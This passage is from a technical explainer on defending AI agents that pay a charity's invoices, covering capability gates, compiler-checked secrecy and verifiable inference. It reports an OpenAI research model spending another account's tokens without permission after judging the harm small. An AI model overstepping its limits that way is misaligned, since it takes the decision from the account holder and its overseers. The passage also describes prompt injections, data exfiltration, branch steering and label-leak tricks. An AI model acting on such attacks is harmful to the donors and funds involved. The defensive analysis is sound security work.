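Schrock's store also handles delegation differently from the forwarder. In the charity's code, the helper's 600 is only a ceiling, and the first agent can spend the money before the helper does. Schrock's store subtracts the 600 from the parent's budget when it creates the child's. The signed capability specifies whether revoking a parent cuts off its children (`cascade`) or leaves them with what they received (`direct`). The charity would want `cascade`, which is what its `stop` function does.

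The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the body that standardises internet protocols. Schrock, whose company develops the protocol, wrote the draft, and as of September 2026 no working group or other formal stream had adopted it. The charity may not need the protocol, because its smart-contract account already keeps one set of totals that every payment must update. The blockchain therefore serves as the shared store for payments made through the account.

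### Three systems tested on agents

Most current agents use tools that accept strings, and replacing all those tools with objects would be a lot of work. Three research systems keep the tools and use ideas from capabilities to control access to them. CapScope gives each agent its own permissions. PORTICO ends a permission when the reason for it ends. AgentCap issues a signed token for each tool call.

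*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO. In its main example, a coding agent has to add a time limit to one file and carry the change into another. The agent starts with access to only the first file and its test. When it asks for the second file, the gate finds a rule that allows this and gives the agent a handle, an opaque code that works for that file and that stage of the task. Once the tests pass, the gate cancels the handle. The agent may remember the file's name, but it can't open the file again without a new grant.

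The event that closes a grant must come from a source the agent doesn't control. PORTICO accepts the result of a test that the gate itself started, but ignores the model's own statement that it has finished. For the charity, the power to pay an invoice could end when the blockchain confirms the payment.

To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a copy that made the same grants but never withdrew them. In ten runs where the agent tried to reread a file after its grant had closed, the copy allowed all ten attempts and PORTICO allowed none. The two designs made this result almost certain. It confirms that the mechanism works but doesn't show how often agents misuse old permissions in ordinary work. In 14 tasks on real software projects, no system recorded a forbidden action, even when the agent had full access.

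In *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), the agent must declare a purpose with each call. A gate checks the purpose, the agent's record and where the important arguments came from before issuing a token. In the sample banking policy, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and works once. The agent must have checked the balance first, and the recipient must appear in a trusted source, such as the user's instructions. An account number that appears only in an incoming email therefore fails the check.

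The charity could apply that test more easily to payees than to amounts. Invoices normally come from outside, so a rule that amounts must come from a trusted source would block every invoice unless staff had already entered the order.

AgentCap also has a trust score, which an attacker could use to stop all of the charity's payments by planting a sentence that provokes a single forbidden request. An agent starts at 0.8, and each refused request multiplies its score by 0.7. The sample policy requires at least 0.8 to send money, so one refusal lowers the agent's score to 0.56 and blocks its payments. Each normal result then closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so the agent needs 79 normal results to get back to 0.8.

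In the main results below, AgentCap and CapScope are each compared with the same agent without a gate. PORTICO is compared with the copy without revocation in the first column of results and with a fixed list of permitted tools in the second.

| System | Unwanted actions, without and with the system | Tasks completed, without and with the system |
|---|---|---|
| CapScope | 47 and 3 of 75 runs | 72 and 68 of 75 |
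| PORTICO | 10 and 0 of 10 attempts to reuse a closed grant | 180 and 161 of 185 |
| AgentCap with GPT-4o | 45.6% and 5.1% of 949 attacks | 3 fewer of 97 with AgentCap |
| AgentCap with GPT-5.4 | 33.2% and 0% of 949 attacks | 7 fewer of 97 with AgentCap |

The AgentCap figures come from AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. On InjecAgent, a public test of 1,054 attacks, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 23.2% to 8.6% with GPT-4o and from 12.0% to 0% with GPT-5.4.

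We can't use these numbers to rank the systems, because the tasks, models and attacks differ. The numbers also probably overstate how well the systems work. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote their policies after reading the descriptions of the test tasks, and ran each test once, without attackers who adapted to the defence. Some attacks still succeeded by using arguments that the policy left unprotected or fields that it didn't mark as untrusted.

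How much an agent can get done under these limits depends heavily on how well the rules anticipate the work. A version of PORTICO that could never grant more than the starting permissions completed only 21% of the 185 runs, against 87% for the full version. Withdrawing permissions also reduced the number of completed runs. In another 42 runs on real projects, PORTICO completed 31, while the version that never revoked anything completed all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to grants that ended too early, rules with no way to renew access, and models that didn't request it again.

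More surprisingly, CapScope made the average repair almost three minutes longer, at 316 seconds compared with 145 without a gate. Bouras and colleagues note that five runs that reached the 15-minute time limit raised the average. AgentCap's checks each took less than 0.2 milliseconds. The figures differ because AgentCap's covers only the check, while CapScope's also includes what the model does after a refusal. In 34 of CapScope's 75 runs the agent tried to carry out the planted instruction, and in 27 of those it tried more than once. Someone who builds a gate should decide how many refusals end the task, since each new attempt takes time and costs money.

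Refusals can also block legitimate work when the agents coordinate badly. In two of CapScope's seven failed repairs, the agent that ran the tests found the right correction but wasn't allowed to make it, and the correction never reached the agent that was allowed to. In three others, the agents fixed the bug but ran out of time.

AgentCap's delegation rule shows why Schrock's shared record matters. The rule requires a child's budget to be no larger than its parent's, but it compares each child with the parent separately. By itself, it doesn't prevent a parent with a budget of one call from creating two children with one call each.

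### What common frameworks check by default

Many developers build agents with ready-made frameworks, which pass the model's tool calls to the right functions. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of three: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the values in a particular call are allowed.

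For example, LangChain looks up the tool the model named, normally checks that the arguments have the right type, and runs the tool. Mellafe Zuvic gave it a call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and the change went through on a simulated payment system because the attacker's account number was valid text. Stripe's toolkit lets developers restrict the kinds of action an agent can take, but its public code forwards the amount and customer that the model supplies. The audit didn't cover Stripe's own servers, which may make further checks.

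All three frameworks leave it to developers to add a check. How much the missing check matters depends partly on the model. Mellafe Zuvic separately tested 27 models by presenting a forbidden action as a necessary part of the task. Cheaper models attempted it in an average of 60% of trials, and the leading models in 19%. Businesses that handle many customers have a reason to choose the cheaper models.

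Mellafe Zuvic's own gate, ScopeGate, blocked the same payout change because the new account wasn't on its list. It also blocked 48 prepared attacks and all 29 forbidden calls from a model that was given the reason for each refusal and tried again. An early version let through the amount NaN ("not a number") because it rejected only amounts greater than the ceiling, and any comparison with NaN is false. The charity's `makePayer` avoids this by requiring the amount to be within the limit, a check that NaN fails.

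ScopeGate's published procedure limits each payment but keeps no running total. The charity's object does keep a total. Its `pay` accepts no payee, so there is no account number that a framework could fail to check.

### A contract that never touches the money

The charity's code uses capabilities to limit the agent. On Agoric's blockchain, the smart contracts themselves are objects that can use only what they have received. This lets Zoe, a program that holds the assets while another contract arranges the trade, give traders a guarantee called offer safety.

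Agoric's *Offer Safety* describes a buyer who offers $100 for an event ticket. The buyer's proposal lists the $100 under `give` and the ticket under `want`, and the buyer deposits the money with Zoe. Agoric's *Zoe Overview* explains that Zoe then sends the contract information about the offer, but not the money. The contract applies its own rules and sends Zoe instructions for redistributing the assets. When the offer ends, the buyer either receives at least the ticket or gets the full $100 back.

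According to Agoric, the guarantee holds even if the contract is faulty or malicious, because the contract never has access to the assets. A trader has to trust Zoe's code, but not the code of every exchange or auction that uses it. Agoric's *How Zoe Ensures You Won't Leave Empty Handed* describes how Zoe also guarantees a payout whatever the contract or the other traders do, so a contract can't keep everyone waiting.

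If the charity's agent sold 4 ether this way and asked for at least 9,850 USDC, it would get its ether back if the exchange could pay only 9,380. Ghosh's post-conditions give similar protection by cancelling a bad trade after it has run, whereas Zoe never lets the exchange hold the assets.

But Zoe doesn't set the minimum, so a deceived agent could still ask for nothing in return. Staff can prevent this with another small object, `sellEther`, which takes only an amount and fills in the `want` part from a price the agent can't change.

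Offer safety can't help much with the printer's invoice because Zoe, which can hold a digital ticket until the $100 arrives, can't hold a box of leaflets.

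## Keeping confidential information from leaving

Suppose the charity wants to thank its donors with a printed letter. Its agent reads the donor list to count how many letters it needs, then emails the number to the printing company. An attacker who has broken into the company's email account has added a line to the company's last message, asking for every donor's name, address and gifts, and the agent pastes the whole list into its reply. Every check passes because the agent is allowed to read the list and email the company.

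Searching outgoing emails for donors' names would catch this reply but miss the same list written backwards or in code. The leak comes from how the two permitted actions connect, and a gate that checks actions one at a time has little information about that connection.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what a program can enforce by watching another program's steps and stopping it before a forbidden one. The charity's gate is a monitor of this kind. It observes a single run, meaning one sequence of actions, and has no information about later steps or about what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

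1. The rule judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can mend it. If the run τ breaks the rule, so does τ followed by any further steps σ.
3. Every breach shows after a finite number of steps. If a run σ breaks the rule, its first i steps already break it, for some i.

Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. "Pay at most 5,000 USDC in total" is one, because the breach happens at the payment that takes the total past 5,000.

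The gate can't enforce a rule like "The landlord eventually gets the rent." However long the agent has gone without paying, it might still pay tomorrow, so it never definitely breaks the rule. If the rent were due by the fifth of the month, a missed payment would be a definite breach, but the gate still couldn't enforce the rule, because it can only stop the agent, and that doesn't get the rent paid. The charity would need something that can act by itself, such as a standing order for the rent.

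Secrecy fails the first condition because a leak may not be visible in the message itself. Suppose the agent emails "Please deliver on Tuesday" but would have written "Wednesday" if a certain person had not been on the donor list. Anyone who knows the code can tell from the email that she is a donor. Detecting the leak requires comparing the email with the one the agent would have sent if the list had been different.

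Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave the name "hyperproperty" to a rule about a system's whole set of possible runs. One of their versions of secrecy looks like this, where =ᴸ and ≈ᴸ mean that an outsider can't tell two things apart:

```
For any two runs t and u that the system can produce:
    if t[0] =ᴸ u[0], then t ≈ᴸ u
```

Here t[0] is the starting state of run t. If two runs start with different donor lists but are otherwise alike, everything an outsider can observe must be the same in both.

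Stopping a program can even create a leak. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible outputs whatever the secret is, so an observer can't be certain of the secret from the output. If we stop every run except those that output the secret bit, the output always reveals it. Blocking more payments, by contrast, can never violate a spending limit.

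A gate can still protect the donor list by enforcing a stricter rule that implies secrecy. Schneider's example is a ban on sending anything after reading a file. The gate allows both reading and sending until the agent first reads a file, then refuses every message. This stops the theft, but it also blocks the legitimate order for 412 letters.

The ban works only if "sending" covers every way information can leave the system. The agent could put a donor's name in the reference line of a payment, or in a web address that it asks a browser to open. Schneider warns that some of these routes may be buried deep in the system. The gate's state must also outlast the session, or the agent could copy the names into a note and email them the next day.

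Schneider's result does not apply to compilers. A compiler examines a program's text before the program runs, so it can rule out leaks in every run at once.

### TACIT

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, use a compiler this way. In their system, TACIT, the agent writes short programs in the language Scala instead of making separate tool calls. Files from folders that staff have marked as secret arrive in a wrapper called `Classified`, which the agent's code can't open. With the donor list, it works as follows:

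1. The agent's model writes a program that reads the list and computes something from it.
2. The Scala compiler works out which capabilities each piece of the program could use, and records them in that piece's type. A function that takes text and writes it to the file `out` has the type `String ->{out} Unit`. The braces list its capabilities, and `Unit` means that it returns nothing of interest. A function that holds no capabilities has a plain arrow, as in `String -> Int`.
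3. The wrapper offers a function called `map`, which applies other code to the hidden text and wraps the result. It accepts only code that holds no capabilities. That code can count or sort donors, but it can't write a file, send a message or print.
4. If the program breaks a rule, none of it runs. The agent gets the compiler's error message and can try again.
5. If the program passes, it runs. When it prints a wrapped value, staff see the content on their own screen, while the agent sees only `Classified(****)`.

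The compiler accepts this program, which counts the lines in the list:

```
requestFileSystem("/charity") {
  val donors = readClassified("/charity/secret/donors.csv")
  val number = donors.map(text => text.count(c => c == '\n'))
  println(number)
}
```

It rejects this one, which tries to copy the list into an ordinary file:

```
requestFileSystem("/charity") {
  val out    = access("/charity/public/copy.txt")
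  val donors = readClassified("/charity/secret/donors.csv")
  donors.map(text => out.write(text))
}

Found:    (text: String) ->{out} Unit
Required: String -> Unit
```

Both programs are adapted from examples by Odersky and colleagues, whose test agents wrote programs like the second one. According to the error message, the reason for the refusal is that the code inside `map` holds `out`.

In an ordinary capability workspace, an agent that has one object for reading the donor list and another for sending email can email the list. With TACIT, the agent can hold both objects but can't email anything that came from the list. The compiler also runs in a "safe mode", which forbids features, such as forced type conversions, that would let a program hide the capabilities it holds.

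Some work on secret text, such as summarising letters of complaint, needs a language model. The agent's own model must not read the letters, because it may run on an outside company's servers and TACIT treats it as a possible attacker. TACIT therefore provides a second model that the charity trusts, for example one running on the charity's own computer. The agent sends this model a wrapped letter with an instruction and gets back a wrapped summary.

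The wrapper stays on everything computed from the list, including the number 412. The agent can't email the number to the printer, although staff can read it on their screen and send it themselves. This is inconvenient, but it follows from the definition of secrecy, because the number depends on the list. Opening the wrapper requires a permission that the agent lacks. The charity could give that permission to a small program that releases only the count.

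### How TACIT did in tests

Odersky and colleagues tested for leaks using a software project with a secret folder that contained access keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 injected attacks, for 120 trials, and added 11 trials in which the user asked for the secrets. Six of those 11 requests used a pretext, such as an administrator's emergency. They ran each model through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in the wrapper and once in plain text.

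| Model | Trials without a leak, wrapped | Trials without a leak, plain | Ordinary tasks completed, wrapped | Ordinary tasks completed, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Without the wrapper, Sonnet leaked twice, both times to a user who gave a pretext. MiniMax leaked in 3 of the 120 injection trials and 8 of the 11 malicious requests. The perfect scores with the wrapper are good evidence that the software works as designed, but weaker evidence that it would stop determined attackers, because Sonnet resisted all of the injections unaided. Sonnet's lower completion rate on plain text may be an artefact, since it often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an attack.

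Writing Scala did little harm to the agents' performance. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, three models did slightly better with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. Odersky and colleagues attribute this to the compiler's error messages and the clearer descriptions of what each tool returns. For each model, at most 7.9% of the programs it wrote for τ²-bench needed a second attempt. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real programming problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it.

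These figures reflect the effect of using the language more than that of hiding data from the agent. The airline and shop tools in τ²-bench returned plain values, so the agents could read everything they fetched. An agent has a harder task when it must work on text it can't see.

Odersky and colleagues also ran TACIT on AgentDojo with two models, and one attack out of more than 1,900 succeeded. In that attack, a user had asked for a room in a particular hotel, and an attacker had planted praise for a rival hotel in its reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but showed the user the reviews, including the planted praise. The benchmark counts this as a success for the attacker because the rival's name appears in the answer. Odersky and colleagues respond that the policy allowed users to read reviews. This is fair, but a user might still act on the planted praise.

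The AgentDojo version of TACIT may also have been less strict than the one in the leak test. According to its instructions to the models, side effects inside `map` happen immediately, which suggests that code handling wrapped text could still take actions such as sending money. If so, the result shows that injected text didn't reach the agent's own model, but not that wrapped data couldn't leave.

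### CaMeL and its labels

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, follows data while the program runs. It uses two models. The planner sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python before anyone opens the untrusted data. The reader handles that data but can't call tools. For an invoice, the planner might write:

```
email  = read_latest_email(sender = printer)
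amount = reader("What sum does this invoice ask for?", email)
pay(printer, amount)
```

An injected sentence in the email may make the reader return 1,900 instead of 1,200, but it can't change the payee or add a step because the plan already exists. CaMeL's interpreter also labels each value with its sources as it runs the program, and checks those labels against a policy before each tool call. The policy might forbid sending anything derived from the donor list to people outside the charity.

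CaMeL's planner has to foresee everything, and the policy checks make that harder. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching the checks on halves the number of AgentDojo banking tasks that CaMeL completes.

Odersky and colleagues criticize CaMeL on several grounds. Its form of Python doesn't let the agent define functions. It can't require a piece of code to be free of side effects, as `map` does. And a value loses its label once it enters a model's conversation as ordinary text.

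The last criticism has limited force for a single agent, because CaMeL's planner never sees the values, but it is correct when one agent sends requests to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents: a coordinator, one that searched a database and one that sent messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, but someone had planted an instruction in the database that said to email the data to an outsider. The coordinator's plan put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request as the user's own words. The messaging agent then sent the applicants' details to both Julie and the outsider.

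Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into two parts. The receiving planner reads the instruction, which must not depend on anything a tool returned. The data travels separately, with its labels, and the planner can refer to it by name but can't read it. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models with 949 attacks each:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, average of five models |
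|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent separately | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

The averages combine very different results. With no defence, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5, so the attacks were too weak to show much about the newest models. CaMeL also ran without any policy on data, so the experiment tested whether injected text could add steps to a plan, not whether secrets could leave through steps already in it.

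On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for several agents, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures happened because an agent committed to a plan before seeing the data and then needed a step the plan didn't contain.

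Untrusted data can also affect which of the plan's steps the agent takes. If the charity's plan is to pay overdue invoices at once and leave the others for staff to review, a dishonest printer can avoid the review by writing "overdue" on its invoice. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this "branch steering" and demonstrates it on agents that operate a computer through its screen, where a fake button can send the agent down a dangerous branch. COBRA, the defence in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), fixes the permitted tools, destinations and arguments for each branch before the agent reads anything untrusted. The charity could, for example, set a lower payment limit on the branch that skips the review.

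### Two leaks in the labels

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's labels can miss a leak even within one agent. Applied to the donor list, their example looks like this:

```
absent = true
found  = true
if "Okafor" is in donors:   absent = false
if absent:                  found  = false
if found:                   send_email(stranger, "She gives")
```

If Okafor is a donor, the third line sets `absent` to false and CaMeL labels it secret. The fourth line then does nothing, so `found` stays true and keeps its public label, and the email goes out. If she isn't a donor, `found` becomes false and no email goes out. Either way, the stranger learns whether she is a donor. CaMeL labels a variable when the program changes it, but here the stranger can learn the secret from a variable the program left unchanged. Schneider found the same limit for monitors, since the leak shows only when the two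 runs are compared.

The second leak comes from refusals. When a policy check stops a program, CaMeL starts again, but its labelling doesn't cover the loop that restarts it. Whether the check stops the program can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. An attacker who can keep the loop going can read out the whole secret.

According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, Multi-CaMeL avoids the second leak because it doesn't retry, but it still has the first because it uses CaMeL's interpreter. They list this as a problem still to fix. Only the planner writes programs, so an injected email can't produce the five lines above, but a hostile planner could. TACIT is designed on the assumption that the model is hostile.

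Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small language that labels every value and the conversation with the model. Their computer-checked proof in Lean shows that secrets can't influence what an outsider sees, except through whether a program finishes. The theorem covers every program in the language, including those a model writes while the agent is running. LLMbda allows functions and recursion, so labelling at run time doesn't require a language as restricted as CaMeL's. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without its policy checks, and it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks.

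### LACUNA

TACIT's agent has to write the code inside `map` without seeing the text the code will process. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with TACIT, relaxes this restriction. In LACUNA, a program can contain a gap, written `agent[T](task)`, where T is the type of result the program needs. When the program reaches the gap, a model writes code to fill it, and the compiler checks that code as if a programmer had typed it there. The code can use only the capabilities available at that point in the program.

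A gap can also go inside `map`. The charity's trusted model then reads the wrapped letter and writes code suited to its content. The compiler still rejects any code that holds a capability, so the content can't leave. None of the rejected code runs, so it can't leave the accounts half-updated.

The results on AgentDojo let us compare the three systems:

| Model and tasks | CaMeL | TACIT | LACUNA |
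|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, office work | 53.8% | 50.5% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, messaging | 48.6% | 40.0% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 63.6% |
| o4-mini-high, banking | 62.5% | 59.0% | 66.0% |
| o4-mini-high, office work | 81.4% | 52.9% | 55.5% |
| o4-mini-high, messaging | 68.6% | 47.6% | 49.5% |
| o4-mini-high, travel | 74.3% | 68.6% | 71.4% |
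| Successful attacks, both models | 1 | 1 | 8 |

The percentages are the share of tasks completed. CaMeL did better than TACIT in six of the eight rows, so Odersky and colleagues are generous to TACIT when they describe the results as comparable. CaMeL led by almost 29 points on office work with o4-mini-high, but it failed nearly all the travel tasks with Gemini.

LACUNA completed more tasks than TACIT in seven rows but let more attacks through. Zhao and colleagues note that the protection depends on how tightly the developer limits the capabilities available at each gap, and that an attacker can still misuse a capability the task needs.

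LACUNA also depends heavily on how well a model writes Scala. On τ²-bench, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% of the tasks with LACUNA, compared with 90.0% for an ordinary tool-calling agent in Zhao and colleagues' table, although they call the two on par. With the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the compiler rejected 89% of the programs for telephone-company tasks, which did no harm but left the customers without help.

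### What can still leak or go wrong

A program can reveal a secret without sending it anywhere. Code inside `map` could finish at once if Okafor is a donor and run for a minute if she isn't, and the agent could tell which from the delay before its next result. Odersky and colleagues exclude such side channels from TACIT's guarantee. If each program leaks one yes-or-no answer, 54 programs are enough to identify a 16-digit card number. The charity can slow this leak by limiting how many programs the agent may run on secret files and by returning results only at fixed times.

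External commands pose a greater risk of leaks. TACIT can let an agent run programs from a list of permitted names, but the compiler doesn't check what those programs do. If the charity permits `python`, the agent can use Python to open the donor list without the wrapper and send it to a stranger. Odersky and colleagues recommend permitting only narrow commands and running them in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to files and the network.

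The guarantee also depends on the Scala compiler and about 1,000 lines of library code. Scala's capability tracking is still experimental. The underlying type system has computer-checked proofs, but there is not yet a proof that safe mode provides the promised secrecy.

None of these systems checks whether an answer is right. A program can miscount the donors and still pass every test, because the compiler checks only what the code can reach and the type of result it returns.

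The trusted second model can also make mistakes, and someone may deliberately deceive it, since it reads the confidential documents in full, including any instructions planted in them. The wrapper stops it from passing secrets to the agent, provided that the model keeps no memory between requests and nobody else can read its inputs. But staff still see its summaries on their screen as ordinary text. If a fraudster's letter leads the model to report that the printing company has changed banks, the donor list stays safe, but an employee may add the fraudster's account to the supplier list.

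## Deciding where the model runs, who holds the keys and who may change the rules

The charity's smart-contract account checks the signature on a payment request and the details of the payment. It can't detect which computer sent the request or which model wrote it, so the cap of 5,000 USDC holds wherever the model runs. The location does affect who can read the donor list, who can tamper with the agent, and how much the charity can later prove about a payment.

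### Ordinary servers and attested hardware

Most agents use a model that runs on an ordinary server. This costs nothing extra and allows any model, including the most capable ones, but a user can't check that a reply came from the advertised model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) notes that a routing service may substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker may alter the text on its way to the user.

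Cronian and Johnson warn that the host can also interfere by stealing keys from an agent that holds funds directly, withholding the agent's outputs, or running the same query repeatedly and picking the answer it prefers. For example, if the agent rejects a doubtful invoice nine times out of ten, a dishonest host can repeat the query until the agent approves it.

Attested hardware makes this harder. The machine encrypts its memory so that even its operator can't read it, and attestation tells a remote user which software is inside:

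1. When the protected machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loads.
2. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a key whose certificate leads back to the manufacturer.
3. The charity's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the published one.
4. If they match, it sends the prompt in encrypted form.

The fingerprint must cover the model's parameters (the numbers that training produced) as well as the program, or the host could load a different model into approved software. The protected machine can create the agent's session key internally, so the host never has a copy. Attestation alone doesn't stop the host from repeating a query, because every repetition comes from approved software.

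Confidential computing now slows a model only slightly if the settings are good. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models on the same server with the protection on and off. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5–3% of its speed with good settings, while poor settings reduced speed by 30–40%. They also ran a model with 397 billion parameters, so large models can run with the protection too. The most capable closed models are harder to get with this protection, though Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI said in November that it was testing such a service.

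Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed the security held, but others have broken it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets with a device attached to the machine's memory. They exploit the way current processors encrypt memory, so a full repair requires new hardware. Guarded data centres resist such attacks better because the attacker needs access to the machine, but guards do little to protect a charity that distrusts the host itself, since the host has access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind attestation on an older AMD server processor. Someone with such a secret could sign false attestations.

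A valid attestation can also prove less than the charity hoped. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) notes that attestation shows which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct. Miller describes a test in which a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and found that someone had used them. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many providers, then disconnected three providers, apparently including one that runs only attested hardware. The hardware may not have failed, because a prompt can also leak before it reaches the protected machine or through a fault in the approved code.

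### Proving the computation

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's parameters, a short value that it can't later match to different parameters. With each reply, it supplies a proof that those parameters produced the reply from the prompt. Anyone can check the proof without running the model, and forging one that passes is practically impossible.

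The proof needs arithmetic with one right answer, but ordinary models use floating-point numbers. These keep a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that the order varies with the software and with how many requests the machine processes together. Models write in text tokens (word fragments, not currency), and one changed text token can change all the later ones.

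Sable therefore proves a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and the provider has to serve that version. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B predicted a different most likely next token from the original at 13.7% of positions in a test text. This may do little harm to useful work, since the whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals in tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

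Making a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. For a request of 4,096 text tokens, the proof took about a minute and a half on one graphics processor and cost 6.4 cents. Ten such calls to handle the printer's $1,200 invoice would add 64 cents. Sable also fixes the random choices with a number that depends on the client, so the host can't run the same query many times and prove only the answer it prefers.

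However, Sable's proof for that request fills 135 mebibytes, far too much for a smart contract to check, so the charity or its auditor would have to check it on an ordinary computer. The proof also reveals some information about the model's parameters. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model, which restricts Sable to models whose parameters are already public.

Anthropic's FlashProve hides the parameters and handles a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 401 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each text token. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that making the proof takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server takes to read the same text. FlashProve covers 1,024 text tokens at a time, roughly 750 words, and the charity's instructions, tool descriptions and invoice could easily exceed that. By default, a proof checks only one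 text token of the reply, though an optional setting checks all of them by a looser standard.

Spot checks take less work than full proofs but give a weaker guarantee. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all intermediate results, then reveals a few for checking. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by an older method. Song's system also checks samples, and lets the provider keep its ordinary floating-point arithmetic. At Song's default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Song tested complete replies only on very small models.

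### Letting the blockchain run the model

A smart contract could also run the model itself if the model used only whole numbers, as Sable's does. Anyone could then verify the result.

Running a model such as Qwen2.5-32B on Ethereum would cost roughly $630,000 to $19 million per text token. The model needs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Ethereum has long charged 5 units of gas for a multiplication and 3 for an addition, so each token would use about 8 × 32.5 billion = 260 billion units. The estimate uses Ghosh's price of 10 cents to $3 for 41,000 units. Even if clever programming cut the cost a hundredfold, each token would still cost more than $6,000.

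Ethereum could run a model with about 5,000 parameters once for 10 cents to $3, the same as Ghosh's tests cost. A model that small might be enough to score a payment for signs of fraud, but not to read an invoice. Other blockchains cost less to use, often because fewer computers repeat the work. On any public blockchain, everyone could normally see the model's parameters and inputs, so the donor list could never be an input.

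| Where the model runs | What the charity can show | Extra cost | Largest model | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary server | Nothing about which model ran | None | Any | The host can swap the model or tamper with its work |
| Attested hardware | Which software the machine loaded | About 1–3% with good settings | At least 397 billion parameters | Faults in the hardware or the approved code |
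| Server with a full proof | Which parameters produced the output that the proof covers | 41 to 93 times the computation | About 401 billion parameters | Altered arithmetic, and large proofs or short texts |
| The blockchain (Ethereum) | Which parameters produced the output | Over $600,000 per text token for a 32-billion-parameter model | Thousands of parameters | Price, and public inputs |

None of this evidence shows that a payment was right, and Song explicitly excludes whether the information outside tools return is true. The contract applies the same payment limits in every row of the table.

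That holds because the gate is on the blockchain, out of the host's reach. If the gate runs on the same server as the model, a host that controls the server can replace the gate. In that case, attestation protects the limit itself, which is why the Airlock relies on it. If the charity uses attested hardware in addition to its contract, a thief who breaks the chip's security may get the session key and donors' private data, but still can't take more than 5,000.

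### Keeping every other key out of reach

The agent should be able to use only one key to the charity's money, the session key. Even if the agent copies it to another computer, the same limits apply to every copy, and revoking the key in the contract disables them all. The keys that can change the contract should be kept on separate devices that the agent's software can't operate.

An agent may find and use keys that the charity didn't give it, so checking only the ones it was given isn't enough. In June 2026, an OpenAI research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app, which it had to run on a test version of Ethereum. It needed test tokens to pay the fees, but its instructions gave it neither a funded wallet nor permission to spend. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model failed to get free tokens and then found a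 funded account whose recovery phrase, which works as a master password, was public. In its logs, the model considered whether it had permission and concluded that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value.

The loss was trivial, but OpenAI drew a serious conclusion from the case, that a model could "substitute its own judgment about likely harm for the account holder's permission." A wallet spending limit would not have helped, because the agent had no wallet. OpenAI has since addressed the problem by adding protections that keep models off the internet during similar tests.

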